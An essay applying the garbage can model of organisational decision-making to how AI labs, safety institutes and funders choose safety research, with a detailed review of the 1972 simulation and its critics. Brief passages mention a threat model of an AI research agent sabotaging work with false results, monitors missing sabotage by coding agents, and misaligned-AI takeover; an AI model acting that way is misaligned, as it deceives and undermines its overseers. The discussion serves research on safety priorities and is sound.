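# How AI labs, safety institutes and funders choose safety work: the garbage can model and its rivals

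## Who chooses AI safety work, and what the garbage can model claims

The garbage can model is a theory of how organisations make decisions. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) proposed that problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arise separately, and that timing does much to determine which of them meet. Organisations therefore often do not start from a problem and then search for a solution. The model came out of studies of universities. It could plausibly also apply to AI safety research, meaning work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, because the organisations that pay for this research must choose among many lines of work whose value nobody can yet measure.

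In June 2026 a group of researchers launched Resolution, a nonprofit that researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In July Resolution announced a $160 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The decision can be described in two ways.

Resolution's founders start with a risk, writing that AI far beyond human ability may arrive within a few years and that alignment may not be ready by then. They also write that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to justify confidence before anyone trains such a system. They conclude that the field needs a large organisation that combines mathematical theory with experiments.

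The other account begins with people and the methods they already had. Geoffrey Irving came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and funds safety research. He is known for debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human judge's verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Irving and others. Daniel Murfet came from Timaeus, a nonprofit. He had left a tenured post in mathematics to apply singular learning theory, which relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. Both methods are on Resolution's list of research areas, and Resolution says the final list will depend on which research directors join.

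Neither account is false. Debate is eight years older than the organisation, which supports the second account. But debate was itself a response to a named problem, how to reward a system correctly when humans cannot judge its work. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* also puts the problem first, presenting the UK team's programme by starting with the inadequacy of existing methods. Launch posts and talks give reasons for a piece of work but seldom record which reason came first.

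### The organisations that choose, and when they do it

Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety teams. These teams choose work when the company sets a budget, when they hire, and when a new model nears release. Release dates may come to matter more. Buhl and colleagues report that several companies have committed to producing safety cases, or similar documents, for future systems that cross set capability thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. A company that must finish one by a launch date will presumably use the tests and methods it has then. Companies also pay for safety work elsewhere. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI created.

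Government institutes answer to ministers and depend on public budgets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented UK AISI, under its earlier name, as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety in the public interest. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, linked the timing to growing concern after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Because the institute tests leading models before release, its schedule depends partly on the companies' release plans.

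An institute also chooses work through calls for proposals. For the first round of the Alignment Project, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 60 projects in 8 countries won grants, and the fund stood at about £27 million.

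A published agenda shapes such a call before anyone applies. In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI's alignment team planned to take promising alignment proposals apart, find the gaps, and pay specialists from fields such as theoretical computer science to fill them. The team focused first on ways to train honest systems, with debate as the worked example.

Philanthropic funders decide grant by grant. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as sources of money, alongside UK AISI. Grant decisions can be quick. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's founders say six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. They receive $108 million outright, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*,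 Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant to date and says it has shortened its investigations and funds teams generously when it believes in them.

A research nonprofit largely decides what to work on when it is founded, raises money and hires senior staff. At Resolution, research directors will have substantial autonomy over direction and hiring in their areas, so choosing a director largely means choosing an agenda. Fellowship programmes such as MATS and SPAR work on a smaller scale and earlier in careers, pairing newcomers with mentors for a first research project. Whoever selects the mentors therefore helps determine which methods the newcomers learn, even if nobody thinks of the selection as a decision about research priorities.

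### Agendas, threat models and theories of change

A safety agenda is a line of research or testing that an organisation staffs and funds to reduce risk from AI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) catalogues the agendas active at the time. Two of its largest categories are interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do.

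People usually justify an agenda with a threat model and a theory of change. A threat model describes how an AI system could cause a particular harm. In the one Buhl and colleagues use, an AI agent doing research inside an AI company sabotages that research, for example by producing false results. A theory of change lists the steps by which a piece of work would reduce risk. In the *Shallow review*, the steps for evaluation are roughly that testers track which capabilities models acquire and when, companies and regulators learn from this which security measures are already necessary, and somebody puts those measures in place. The testers do not control the last step. The reviewers say evaluation is arguably only a useful input to safety work, not safety work itself.

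An agenda can run without a written theory of change. The *Shallow review* listed more than 1,000 full-time staff working on training that adjusts a model's outputs to human preferences, but it supplied the theory of change for this work itself and labelled it "imputed". The reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry, so they may have missed an existing one. At the Alignment Project, shortlisted applicants worked with UK AISI staff to sharpen their theories of change. That is ordinary good practice in grant-making, but it means that a polished theory of change in a funded proposal is poor evidence of how the applicant came to the project.

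### Organized anarchies

Cohen and colleagues meant their model for what they called organized anarchies: organisations, or parts of organisations, that meet three conditions.

One condition in the garbage can model is that goals are inconsistent or ill-defined, so members discover what they want partly by acting. Safety researchers do disagree about aims. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many of them would probably define the field as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI. In practice, it says, they and the governance bodies use a different concept and treat some research on harms as marginal. The 17 expert interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between March 2023 and February 2024, also found disagreement. Seven respondents accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes control, two explicitly rejected it, and there was no consensus on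 the field's past mistakes. However, disagreement about aims across a field does not prove that any one organisation is confused about its own. The British institute's founding mission is a closer example. The UK government expressed it as minimising surprise, and staff cannot tell from that phrase alone whether to study hacking or deception first.

Another condition is unclear technology, where "technology" means an organisation's way of producing results. Members work by trial and error because they do not understand which of their procedures succeed, or why. Alignment research fits this condition well. UK AISI's alignment team wrote in 2025 that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks). Resolution's founders concede that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.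 Evaluation fits less clearly, since a tester can at least check whether a model completed a task.

The remaining condition is fluid participation, which means that people give different amounts of time and effort to different decisions, and the people taking part keep changing. For example, researchers left UK AISI and Timaeus for Resolution. Fluid participation also includes more ordinary cases, such as an expert missing a planning meeting because a model launch has taken up the week.

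Cohen and colleagues held that these conditions partly describe any organisation, some of the time, and that a theory of organized anarchy would never explain everything an organisation does. The question for AI safety is therefore how much of the choice of safety work the theory explains.

### The four streams and how they meet

In the garbage can model, a decision happens when four largely independent streams meet. A hypothetical government institute with a budget round due in March can illustrate them.

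- **Problems** are whatever concerns people inside or outside the organisation. A minister's worry about AI-assisted hacking is one. So is a researcher's stalled promotion, because the model counts careers, status and pay as problems too.
- **Solutions** are products that somebody already has. Last year one of the institute's teams built a set of tests for dangerous chemistry knowledge, and it would like to use them again.
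- **Participants** are people with limited time. The institute's best specialist in hacking is busy with another project until April.
- **Choice opportunities** are occasions on which the organisation is expected to decide, here the March budget round.

The "garbage can" is the choice opportunity. Participants throw in whatever problems and solutions they have to hand, and what ends up in the can depends on which other cans are open and how quickly someone empties this one. In the invented institute, the chemistry team comes to the March meeting, hears about the minister's worry, and offers to adapt its tests to hacking. The institute funds the work. If the meeting had been in April, the specialist might have proposed something better.

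Coupling means attaching a problem to a solution at a decision. It is loose when timing and availability explain the match better than fit does, as in this example. Looseness is a matter of degree. Cohen and colleagues wrote that content, relevance and competence partly control the matching, so they did not claim it is random. They wrote that it also depends on timing, the particular mix of open decisions and the overall load, which is the effort needed to solve all current problems compared with the effort available.

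Two sets of rules restrict each decision. The access structure determines which problems people may raise, and the decision structure determines who may take part. If the invented institute had let only its cyber team speak on hacking, it would have changed its decision structure, and the chemistry tests would probably have gone unused.

In the model, an open choice opportunity can close in three ways. Two of these are called resolution, which is unrelated to the nonprofit, and oversight, which here means overlooking a problem, although safety researchers use the word for supervising AI systems. The examples are again invented.

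A decision by *resolution* solves the problems attached to it after people have worked on them for some time. For example, a company learns that its monitoring software misses a type of sabotage by coding agents. Its safety team compares three remedies over two months, and the company pays for the one that catches the sabotage.

A decision by *oversight* happens quickly, before any problem attaches to it. For example, an institute with money to spend before the financial year ends might renew a contract for an existing set of tests in an afternoon, while the staff who doubt that the tests measure anything important are busy with a different decision.

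*Flight* takes longer. A nonprofit tries to hire a research lead, and its members turn the appointment into an argument about whether to work on deception or misuse. For months they can't agree on a candidate. Then the board announces a strategy review, everyone takes the argument there, and the nonprofit fills the post within days without having settled the argument.

An outsider who saw only the contract, budget line or new appointment could not tell these three apart. That matters because, in Cohen and colleagues' computer simulation, resolution was the most common way of deciding only under restricted conditions.

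### Four views of the same choices

The garbage can model supports the view that safety work is method-led. On this view, the available people, tools and skills mainly drive the choice of work, and the risk given as justification is whichever one was under discussion when the money became available. UK AISI describes a related tendency. It says the most critical alignment problems are hard to identify, so researchers focus on problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable and neglect others.

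A rival view holds that choice is risk-led, meaning that organisations assess the risks first and then choose methods to address them. Most published agendas read this way, including Resolution's. A more sceptical view holds that choice is interest-led, driven by money, mandates and imitation. Resolution's founders provide a small piece of evidence for this view, because they list among the advantages of size that one large organisation gives funders a larger single target for their money.

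Another view is that starting from a method is good research practice. Its defenders can accept everything the garbage can model claims about the order of events and still deny that anything has gone wrong. Scholars of organisations have made the general case. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* (2021) takes up the idea that chaotic and conflict-ridden organisations can be adaptively rational, with a focus on US lawmaking, and Levine defends such institutions outright in *in defense of institutions as “garbage cans”*.

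Levine puts the citations of the 1972 article at nearly 15,000, but there appears to be no published study that formally applies the full model to AI safety research. The closest work addresses related questions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a community with close networks, shared jargon and some danger of uniform thinking, which bears more on how ideas spread than on how an organisation picks its projects. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) writes that policy groups saw a "policy window" open after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s, in a theory of government agendas that adapted the garbage can model, but Leicht writes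 about political advocacy, not the choice of research. Calling any particular safety organisation a garbage can is therefore an inference, based for now mostly on agendas, launch posts and grant announcements that the organisations wrote after making their decisions.

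## How the model works, what its simulation found and where it fails

Cohen and colleagues presented their theory both in words and as a computer simulation. The simulation is much simpler than the verbal theory, and it produced all the article's numerical results. Whether those results can support any claim about AI safety organisations depends partly on how well the simulation matches the verbal theory.

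### The set-up

Each run of the simulation follows an imaginary organisation with 10 participants through 20 time periods. One choice opportunity opens and two problems arrive in each of the first 10 periods, for a total of 10 choices and 20 problems. Nothing new arrives after that.

Participants contribute energy, which stands for time and effort. Together they supply 5.5 units per period, or 110 over the whole run. The program multiplies this energy by a "solution coefficient", a number between 0 and 1 that represents how easily the organisation can find solutions at the time. In the reported runs the coefficient is always 0.6, so 66 of the 110 units count towards decisions.

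Cohen and colleagues then varied four features of the organisation, with three settings for each.

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Load | Each problem needs 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units of energy, so all 20 together need 22, 44 or 66 |
| Access structure | Open: any problem can attach to any choice. Hierarchical: important problems can reach more choices, and important choices admit only important problems. Specialised: each problem can reach one choice, and each choice admits two problems |
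| Decision structure | Open: any participant can work on any choice. Hierarchical: important participants can work on more choices, and important choices admit only important participants. Specialised: each participant has one choice |
| Energy distribution | Important participants have less energy than the others, the same amount, or more |

"Importance" here is only a rank. Under hierarchical access, the highest-ranked choice is open to just 2 of the 20 problems, and the lowest-ranked is open to all 20.

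Four features with three settings each give 81 types of organisation. The simulation ran each type four times, combining two random arrival orders for choices with two for problems, which makes 324 runs. These arrival orders are the only random part of the program. Four combinations are a small sample for a theory that gives so much weight to timing.

### Three rules and a worked example

Three rules connect these elements. The first is that participants can make a choice only after spending as much effective energy on it as all its attached problems require in total. The energy spent on a choice accumulates from one period to the next.

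Under the second rule, each participant works on only one choice per period. They pick, from the choices open to them, the one that was closest to a decision at the end of the previous period, meaning the one with the smallest gap between the energy required and the energy already spent.

Under the third rule, problems move in the same way, each attaching to the accessible choice that is closest to a decision. Since problems can't move by themselves, the rule can be read as describing people who raise a grievance or worry at whichever meeting looks likely to decide something soon.

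Suppose five researchers at a government institute have to settle a testing budget. Three problems are attached to it: AI-assisted hacking, deception by models, and help with chemical weapons. Each researcher has 0.55 units of energy per period, so together they supply 5 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.65 effective units. If each problem needs 2.2 units, the budget needs 6.6. The researchers therefore settle it in four periods and solve all three problems, which makes it a decision by resolution.

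Now suppose a second choice, the appointment of a team leader, opens after two periods, when the researchers have spent 3.3 units on the budget. Where the hacking problem goes depends on the gap each choice would have without it. The budget's other two problems need 4.4 units, so its gap is 1.1. The appointment has no problems attached yet, so its gap is zero, and the hacking problem moves there. The arithmetic is the same for the other two problems, so they move as well. The budget now requires no energy and has already received 3.3 units, so the program counts it as decided.

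That is a decision by flight. The program credits effort to the choice, not to the problem, so the 3.3 units stay with the budget and work on the three problems has to start over.

Flight can also be partial. If only one problem had left, the budget would have needed 4.4 units, and the researchers would have settled it one period later, solving two problems. Cohen and colleagues counted such mixed cases as resolution and acknowledged that this slightly exaggerates how often resolution occurs.

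The appointment is decided by oversight if the institute's access rules keep all three problems away from it. With no problem attached, it needs no energy and closes in the same period it opens. Under the second rule, all five researchers go to it because it is the choice closest to a decision. One of them would have been enough, and the budget is delayed by a period while they are away.

### What the runs produced

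On average, the simulated organisations left only 1 of their 10 choices unmade but 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. A shortage of effort does not explain this, because the total effective energy equalled what the problems needed even under the heaviest load and was three times that amount under the lightest.

The model's set-up partly explains this. Participants can solve a problem only through a choice, and no new choices open after the tenth period, so an unsolved problem may have no open choice left to attach to. Real organisations hold another budget round the next year. The figure of 12.3 is therefore more useful for comparing simulated organisations than for estimating how many problems a real one leaves unsolved.

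The share of choices that resolved at least one problem depended heavily on the access structure.

| Load | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialised access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Heavy | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| All | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Specialised access does best because a problem that can reach only one choice has to stay there until someone deals with it, which almost rules out flight. Open access does worst, and under a moderate load only 4% of its choices resolved any problems.

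More load generally made results worse, but not steadily, as the recovery from 0.04 to 0.35 under open access shows. As load rose, choices stayed open longer and participants switched between them more often. Sometimes a small change in load reversed the outcome. In organisations with open access, open participation and the most energy at the top, every decision resolved problems under a light load and none did under a moderate one.

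Specialised access also has a drawback. Cohen and colleagues measured problem latency, the number of periods in which the organisation has recognised a problem but has not attached it to any choice. In an invented example, an institute's cyber and chemistry teams both know about a new threat, but neither team's budget covers it. Two of the simulated organisations differed only in access structure, as both had a moderate load, a hierarchical decision structure and equal energy.

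| Measure | Hierarchical access | Specialised access |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that resolve problems | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Periods problems spent attached to a choice, unsolved | 200 | 78 |
| Periods problems spent recognised but unattached | 30 | 151 |
| Periods choices spent open | 28 | 39 |

Specialisation doubled the share of decisions that resolved problems, but problems waited five times as long to get onto any agenda, and choices took longer. Decisions were quick, however, when each problem could reach only one choice but anyone could work on any choice. When problems could reach any choice but each choice had only one participant, results were remarkably stable under changes in load. Virtually every decision was made, with little energy, but virtually no problems were solved.

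In organisations with a hierarchy, important choices that arrived early were unexpectedly more likely to end in flight or oversight than unimportant choices that arrived early (86% of cases against 54%). Cohen and colleagues connected this to the way major decisions in complex organisations often appear to "just happen". A simpler explanation may be that the access rules let few problems reach an important choice, so it is more likely to have none attached when participants get to it.

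Important problems, by contrast, were solved comparatively often. Under hierarchical access, the organisation solved 44% to 48% of the problems that were important, early or both, but only 25% of those that were neither. The simulation therefore doesn't show that organisations ignore what matters most, though they tended to solve important problems at unimportant meetings.

To illustrate how the model might apply to real organisations, Cohen and colleagues guessed which settings suited different kinds of American university and what a fall in resources would do to them. In the model, the share of decisions that resolved problems at large, rich universities fell from 68% to 21% and later recovered to 65%. They conceded that the exercise depended on many assumptions and that different assumptions would give different results. The same caution applies to assigning settings to an AI company or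 a safety institute.

According to the article, the garbage can process resolves problems poorly, but it lets an organisation make choices and solve some problems even when goals conflict and people are distracted. The article also names pure research as a setting where nobody should try to remove the conditions that produce the process.

### The missing solutions

The 1972 program doesn't simulate the behaviour in the article's best-known phrase, which describes an organisation as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer".

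The program tracks individual problems, participants and choices, but not individual solutions. It represents solutions only through the coefficient of 0.6, which reduces everyone's effort by the same proportion whatever they are working on. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that this amounts to a single solution that the organisation uses for every decision. In a few extra runs the coefficient changed over time, but at any given time it was still the same for every decision.

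Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their simulation simplifies the verbal theory. The theory matches specific solutions to specific problems, but the simulation models only the rate at which solutions flow in. Its 324 runs therefore provide no evidence that AI safety work is method-led, with people starting from a solution and looking for problems it fits. Support for that view has to come from the verbal theory and from observation of real organisations.

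The simulated participants also have no goals or preferences, not even unclear ones. They go to whichever choice is nearest to completion. The simulation therefore cannot show what difference it makes when safety researchers disagree about what their field is for.

### The lockstep problem

For almost three decades, people discussing the model largely ignored what its program did. Then Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, analysed the code and ran it again. They found that the simulated participants and problems move in lockstep, which is very different from the fluid, partly accidental encounters in the verbal theory. They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible. They also argued that the verbal theory was an inadequate foundation for scientific progress, and that later work had made many of the original faults worse.

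The three problems moved in lockstep, all leaving the institute's budget for the appointment, because the program applied the same arithmetic to each. The same arithmetic applies to the five researchers, so they would leave too. The program would then record a decision on the budget with no problem attached to it and nobody working on it. Fioretti and Lomi report that Bendor and colleagues identified this kind of decision in the original simulation, and they agree that the fault is serious.

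Other reconstructions also found participants moving together. *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator* (Inamizu, 2006) found that under an open structure participants, and occasionally problems, moved as a group. Earlier readers had assumed that an open structure would keep producing new combinations.

Lockstep also complicates the comparison of access structures. Under specialised access, problems cannot crowd onto the same choice, because each choice admits only two. Some of the gap between 0.26 and 0.58 may therefore reflect whether problems can herd, and a rule that made them herd less might narrow it. This is an inference from the rules, which the original article never varied.

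Olsen (2001) replied on behalf of the original programme in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*. His main objection was that the critics had a narrow notion of valuable political science, and he thought their proposed rescue was alien to the spirit of the work. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he also defended the code's movement rule as deliberate, meant to convey that members of an organisation often go from one decision to the next, meeting the same problems each time without solving them.

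This reply explains the rule but undermines one of the article's findings, that people and problems tend to follow each other around. Cohen and colleagues reported this tendency as a result of the simulation. If the programmers put it in on purpose, the simulation cannot be evidence for it. Fioretti and Lomi make the same objection.

A different defence is that the simulation never mattered much. Healy, in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science*, quotes the sociologist John Meyer, who held that the imagery of decoupling was central to the article, meaning that an organisation's policies, structures and practices are often only weakly linked. Meyer thought the critics had attacked the simulation because they could not effectively attack that idea. He has a point, since a bug in the simulation's code cannot refute a claim about universities. But anyone who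 makes this defence can no longer cite the simulation as support, including its figures on load and access.

The sociologist John Padgett takes a position between these two. Glynn, Greve and Rao, in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, quote him describing the herding as a nonessential feature of the 1972 code that nevertheless drove a number of its results. If he is right, researchers should be able to replace the movement rule and see which results remain.

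### What people do in the same situation

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) tested the movement rule on people. They built a close replica of the original program, reduced it to 4 participants, 8 choices, 16 problems and 10 periods, and replaced the simulated participants with human players. Sixty-four people in Denmark and Italy played in groups of four. A screen showed them how much effort each choice needed and how much their group had already put into it. Any player could work on any choice, while the problems had hierarchical access to choices. Each group played 10 rounds, and its pay rose with the number of problems it solved.

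The groups solved an average of 2.98 of 16 problems, compared with 2.64 for the simulation. Flight and oversight accounted for 62% of their decisions and 60% of the simulation's. The groups did not improve over the 10 rounds. In interviews afterwards, players said they had confused one another as they tried to adapt.

These similar totals came from rather different behaviour. When players had at least two choices available, they followed the 1972 rule 57% of the time. In 34% of cases they did the opposite and went to the choice furthest from a decision. Knudsen and colleagues regard the overall match as a success for the theory. That success is qualified because their set-up fixed the arrival times, the access rules and the way effort accumulates, which could push quite different players towards similar totals.

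The experiment also shows that this pattern can occur without confusion about goals. The players shared one clear goal and were paid to pursue it, but most of their decisions still resolved nothing. They had to guess where the others would go while the problems kept moving. A safety organisation could show the same pattern if all its staff agreed about which risks mattered but struggled to coordinate.

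Knudsen and colleagues then replaced the movement rule in their simulation. When the simulated participants picked choices at random, they solved 6.04 problems on average, more than twice as many as under the original rule, and flight and oversight fell to 42% of decisions. Performance also improved as more participants went for the hardest choices. Much of the poor problem-solving in this version of the model therefore comes from everyone pursuing whatever is nearly finished, a specific habit that one can check for in an organisation.

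### Rebuilding the model with solutions in it

Fioretti and Lomi wrote a new simulation that follows the verbal theory. It is an agent-based model, in which the overall pattern emerges from many separate objects following simple rules. The objects are participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems, and they wander at random over a grid. Participants have a level of ability, solutions a level of efficiency and problems a level of difficulty.

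If a participant, an opportunity and a solution meet on a square of the grid without a problem, the result is a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the participants resolve it when their combined ability, multiplied by the solution's efficiency, is large enough for the problem's difficulty. Otherwise the decision is blocked until an opportunity carries a problem away, which is this model's version of flight. Flight does not guarantee a decision here, and most flights did not immediately lead to one.

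The standard version has 100 participants, 200 opportunities, 100 solutions and 400 problems, and runs for 200 steps. Each participant has an ability of 1, each solution an efficiency of 1 and each problem a difficulty of 1.5, so a problem needs at least two participants. The published results are averages over 100 runs.

As Fioretti and Lomi restate the eight findings of 1972, five survived:

- Most decisions solve no problem.
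- Organisations perform worse when problems are harder.
- Some problems stay unsolved for a long time whatever the structure.
- Participants keep meeting the same problems.
- Important opportunities are the least likely to solve problems.

The rebuild strengthens the fourth finding most, because nothing in the new program makes participants and problems move together. In one set of runs, about 63% of participants' encounters with problems were with problems they had already met, compared with about 16% for solutions and about 13% for opportunities. Blocked problems get carried off and turn up again later. Getting this result without programming it in answers the complaint that it was built into the original model.

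The first finding is even more robust within the model, where oversight was the main way of deciding under every setting that Fioretti and Lomi tried. They explain that oversight needs only three randomly moving objects to land on the same square, which is much more likely than the four that resolution needs. Resolution also requires enough ability. Oversight therefore dominates almost by construction, so the result tells us little about real organisations, where people do not usually arrive at meetings at random and a manager can invite the person who raised the problem.

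A similar doubt applies to important opportunities. Fioretti and Lomi explain that unimportant opportunities resolve more problems in the rebuild simply because every participant and every problem can reach them. The finding therefore follows mainly from defining importance as restricted access. It would apply to a safety organisation only if most of the people and problems concerned were shut out of its major decisions.

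The new simulation did not confirm three of the 1972 findings: that the choices organisations fail to make are mostly the most and least important ones, that organisations solve important problems first, and that the effects of hierarchy and specialisation are too entangled to separate.

The rebuild also produced different results from the original on access rules. Restricting access reduced the number of unsolved problems in the 1972 runs, but hierarchical or specialised structures sharply increased it in the new simulation. In both versions, restricting access left problems waiting longer before they reached a decision. A reformer who restricts access can therefore be more confident of causing delay than of reducing the number of unsolved problems.

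### Later models and the question of fit

Since then, researchers have moved further from the original program. Glynn and colleagues treat an organisation as a queue, in which problems arrive at random and wait for the next free problem solver. Suppose that there are *c* solvers, that each can finish *μ* problems per period, and that *λ* problems arrive per period. The organisation then uses a fraction *u* = *λ*/(*cμ*) of its capacity. When *u* is close to 1, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is roughly

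1/(*cμ*) × 1/(1 − *u*).

The second factor is 10 at 90% of capacity and 20 at 95%, so a small increase in work doubles the delay. This effect doesn't require herding, and it supports the 1972 claim that load matters a great deal.

The queue can also drop problems that have waited too long. This speeds up decisions but leaves those problems unsolved, and Glynn and colleagues warn that staff with incentives tied to speed will be tempted to drop problems. A safety team with more models than it can test before their release dates could presumably face the same temptation.

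Two of the critics, Bendor and Shotts, later built their own models in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012), giving participants preferences, limited attention and a tendency to make mistakes. Behaviour in the three models can be chaotic in the short run, but the models yield testable predictions that depend on how much participants disagree, what they pay attention to and how often they err. In one model, patterns based on timing arose by themselves, but only when participants' preferences also imposed some order. If that holds more generally, evidence that timing affected a funding decision would not show that the funder's aims were irrelevant.

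None of these simulations can settle whether organisations start with existing methods and look for risks to apply them to, because none represents how well a given method suits a given risk. Even in Fioretti and Lomi's model, any solution can be used on any problem, and in the standard version all solutions are equally efficient. In the basic queue, a solution is only the time a solver needs. Fioretti and Lomi suggest a refinement in which specific solutions can attach only to specific problems. Such a simulation could compare organisations that search for the most suitable method with those that use whichever method is at hand, and show how often the two would fund the same work.

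## The view that methods and people come first

The case that AI safety work is method-led starts from uncertainty. If experts disagree about which risks matter most and which methods reduce them, even a careful assessment of the risks will leave many projects looking about equally worthwhile. Organisations then need another way to choose, and the obvious one is to pick projects their staff already know how to do. The case still has to rest on evidence about the people and organisations that do the work.

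This argument works only if AI safety at least roughly meets the three conditions of an organized anarchy and something keeps people attached to their methods while the risks under discussion change.

### Disagreement about the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts on 24 risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. They also chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of lists.

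The severity ratings are little more help to an organisation setting priorities, because the experts considered many risks serious but did not agree on which should come first. The five highest-rated risks, which range from dangerous AI capabilities to false information, averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards.

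This panel was much broader than the staff of any safety organisation. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) covers a group closer to the people who choose the work, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. Part of that spread comes from the wording, since respondents disagreed about what counts as losing power. Someone who estimates 20% might also fund the same project as someone who estimates 60%.

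Their disagreement about resources is harder to dismiss. Respondents who expected AI capable of automating most jobs by about 2032 leaned towards more work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Most respondents (43 of 59) wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited like-minded people and given them memos that promoted this concern. An organiser who replied agreed about the invitations but thought the memos had made less difference. If the guests were unusually like-minded, disagreement is probably wider across the whole field than among the respondents.

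### Disagreement about what works

The evidence for unclear technology is stronger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers still get past the safeguards on AI models at a high rate, and developers have tested some safeguards in the real world much less than others. The summit's guests disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. People who disagree this much about the results so far will struggle to learn from them which methods to keep.

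There is some evidence on the other side. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored areas of technical research by multiplying importance by tractability, each rated out of five. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, and forecasting what models will be able to do ranked first. These results suggest some agreement about methods, though it may be shallow. The survey drew on 53 experts but covered 105 areas, and the counts printed beside the scores suggest that only four people rated tests of hacking ability. Tests also measure a danger without removing it, so experts can agree on testing without agreeing on how to make a dangerous model safe.

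The scoring favors problems that suit existing methods, because tractability depends on which tools and skills researchers already have. A problem with an importance of 5 and a tractability of 2 scores 10, while one with an importance of 3 and a tractability of 4 scores 12. This may be a sensible way to spend money, but the ranking looks like an assessment of risk when it partly reflects which methods are available.

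### Movement of staff

There is less evidence for the remaining condition, fluid participation. One example is the researchers who left UK AISI and Timaeus for Resolution. Another comes from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand. It was written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits, the MATS fellowship and universities. According to a footnote, one of them has since joined Anthropic. A respondent to the survey of safety leaders thought that most safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs".

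Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Most of its specialists must therefore be fairly new to it. But none of this gives a turnover rate or shows that safety researchers change jobs more often than other AI researchers.

Job changes are also only a rough sign of fluid participation. A researcher who takes the same method from an institute to a company may be just as committed to the work as before.

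Such moves do matter to the method-led view, though in a way that differs from the 1972 model. That model treats solutions and participants as separate streams, but in AI safety a new specialist often brings a method along, as at Resolution. Discussing risks at the next budget round may then be too late to change the method. This is an inference from a few cases, but it implies that the appointment is the decision to examine.

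### How people carry methods

On this view, people's training shapes which safety work they choose. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety, were on interpretability in June 2023. Interpretability hackathons run by the nonprofit Apart Research drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. Segerie included himself in the criticism. He wrote that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, asked himself "how can I recycle that?", and went into interpretability without asking many more questions.

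The method-led view predicts this order of events. The project counts are weaker evidence than the confession, since students may pick a project for practice without thinking it the most important. The counts are also old, and Charbel-Raphaël later welcomed the fact that ARENA and MATS had broadened their teaching.

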